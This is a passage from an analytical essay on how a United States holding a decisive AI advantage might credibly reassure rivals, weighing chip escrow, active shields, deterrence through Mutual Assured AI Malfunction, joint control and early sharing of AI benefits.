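The most practical proposal is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. A deposit with a repayment date would not deter an attack after that date, since Washington could wait for its money and then attack. The suggested alternative is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked another country, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

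This arrangement is clever because the United States would lose little by keeping its promise. But a country made rich by AI might not mind losing the chips, and it might take them back by force unless the host destroyed them first. The host would also have to resist American pressure, which European companies failed to do over Iran, so suitable hosts may be rare.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and the United States was not secretly building ordinary weapons as well. An American commander might also fake an enemy attack to unlock the shields, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler lock that stops a missile from entering a certain country's airspace would be harder to fool, because it depends only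 on the missile's location.

The last mechanism, automatic degradation, would damage the United States if the country struck first, for example by cutting power to important military data centres. An enemy could try to trigger it with forged evidence, so the harsher the penalty, the more certain Washington would want to be that the trigger was reliable.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically if a participant reported a serious breach and the Security Council did not vote to keep them lifted. The precedent is less encouraging than it looks because the sanctions could return only against Iran. The agreement contained no penalty for the United States when it withdrew in 2018.

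### How much reassurance does a rival need?

The pessimistic conclusion so far depends on the assumption that the rival is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain, and that this uncertainty makes restraint more feasible. A second example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States used a decisive advantage to destroy its government, and would lose 30 by starting a war to prevent this. The rival should start the war only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 30 percent. Now suppose it sees a 30 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to attack. The chance of an attack is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent. The rival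 expects to lose 6 by waiting and 30 by fighting, so it waits.

The rival would wait even though it sees a 40 percent chance that a dominant America would destroy it. It would wait even if it were certain of American malice, because its total risk of destruction would then be only 15 percent. With these numbers, doubts about the technology are enough to prevent the war, and a promise of restraint makes no difference.

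The promise starts to matter when those doubts fade. Suppose AI advances until the rival sees a 90 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and an 80 percent chance that the United States would be the one to gain it. With the same 40 percent chance of abuse, the danger is about 29 percent, just below the threshold. If the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse rose to 50 percent, perhaps because of an election, the danger would reach 36 percent and the rival would attack. So reassurance is most useful when the American lead is obvious, which is also when the power-shift problem makes it hardest to believe.

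The first two probabilities are disputed. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, the American research institute where Guest works, suggests that even an early superintelligence might struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. That would keep the total low. But IAPS also expects China to have time to notice an American breakthrough that takes months or years, so Chinese leaders might revise their estimates while they could still act.

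The example leaves out a lot:

- A government may value its survival at far more than 100. If it counts its own destruction as a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 3 percent, and a 6 percent danger is enough to make it attack.
- Acting first need not mean war. If sabotaging a data centre cost the rival only 5, it would do so at any danger above 5 percent.
- Acting first may fail, or may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.
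- The three probabilities are probably linked. A government that sees the United States racing for a decisive advantage may take the race itself as evidence of bad intentions.
- Several nuclear states would be making this calculation, and only one of them has to decide to attack.

The example is also only about whether a rival is frightened enough to strike. A country that sees a 6 percent chance of its own destruction does not believe it is dealing with a benign power. It has good reason to build weapons, look for allies and refuse to depend on American AI.

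### Can conduct reassure, or only deterrence?

*AI and Grand Strategy*, published in January 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, also makes a case for restraint, but in a different sense. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen want the United States to take on fewer military commitments, invest in its economy, and rely more on trade and diplomacy. They argue that China's pursuit of AI power is not an existential threat to a country protected by nuclear weapons. They also warn that punitive trade controls invite retaliation, as China's controls on critical minerals showed.

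Foreign governments could watch such a policy happen, which gives it an advantage over a promise. Several years without raids or new export bans might do more than any declaration to persuade a rival that the United States is less hostile than it had thought. But CSIS does not offer a way to bind later presidents, and a country can quickly resume an aggressive policy. CSIS also expects drones to replace many soldiers, which would save money but might make the next intervention easier to start. It still wants the United States to try to lead the world in AI, though it expects several centres of power to remain.

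Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think reassurance of any kind will fail. "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them," they write. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise of peaceful use. They expect powerful states to threaten to sabotage any project that looks likely to give a rival total dominance. They want to turn those threats into a stable system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Governments would state what they would not tolerate, above all AI systems that design their own successors without human involvement. They would start with mild interference and agree on ways to inspect one another's projects.

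Patell and Guest object that this pessimistic view assumes trust is impossible without asking whether a state could build it deliberately. The objection is fair, but their own analysis supports much of the pessimism, because the measures the United States could adopt soon would only weakly constrain a state with a decisive lead, and the strong ones don't exist yet. The two sides disagree more about how frightened rivals already are than about whether promises of restraint can be believed.

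Deterrence has serious problems too. Critics say a government might attack too early on poor intelligence. They also say the threat would not deter a determined state, which would be about as badly off if it gave up its project as if a rival wrecked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates the danger of mistaken attacks. They are probably right, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as self-defence could make such attacks more common.

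### What would be more believable than sharing later?

Mutual vulnerability requires the least trust. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If the United States left its data centres exposed, China could enforce the bargain itself by threatening to attack them if the United States broke its promise. Nuclear weapons already provide this kind of leverage, which is why the threat to them matters so much. But vulnerability protects only states that can do serious damage, so it would not help Indonesia, and it gives nobody a share of AI's benefits.

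Joint control would offer more assurance. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate as long as it is confident that the other will too. It contrasts this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. If racing risks a great-power war or an AI that nobody controls, both governments should prefer a jointly controlled project to racing to win. A promise to cooperate is then easier to believe, because keeping it serves the promiser's own interest. But each side would need to know that the other had no secret project, and a leading state that thought it could win safely would again have a reason to cheat even if the other side cooperated.

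In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority over atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and might have refused any terms. Still, the proposed order gave him an easy reason to refuse, because his country would have had to submit to inspection while the Americans kept their monopoly. Lead-then-share follows the same order, with the leading country giving up its advantage last.

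Recipients would depend less on a promise of restraint if the leading state shared AI before it became dominant. A government cannot easily take back knowledge, a downloaded model or a factory that it has handed over, so the recipient does not need to predict what a later president will want. Early sharing also creates partners who can object while their objections still matter, which is when the kind of institution Ikenberry describes has the best chance of working.

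Defenders of an American lead reply that handing over the most capable models would spread dangerous abilities and use up the time that Amodei wants for safety work. That is a good reason not to give everyone the weights of the best model, but a much weaker reason to hold back medicines, fixes for software flaws, or help with building data centres, none of which would give a rival much military power. If Washington shared those now, Indonesia and Brazil would have benefits they could keep whatever happened later. But only limits on the lead itself could protect China against a decisive American advantage.
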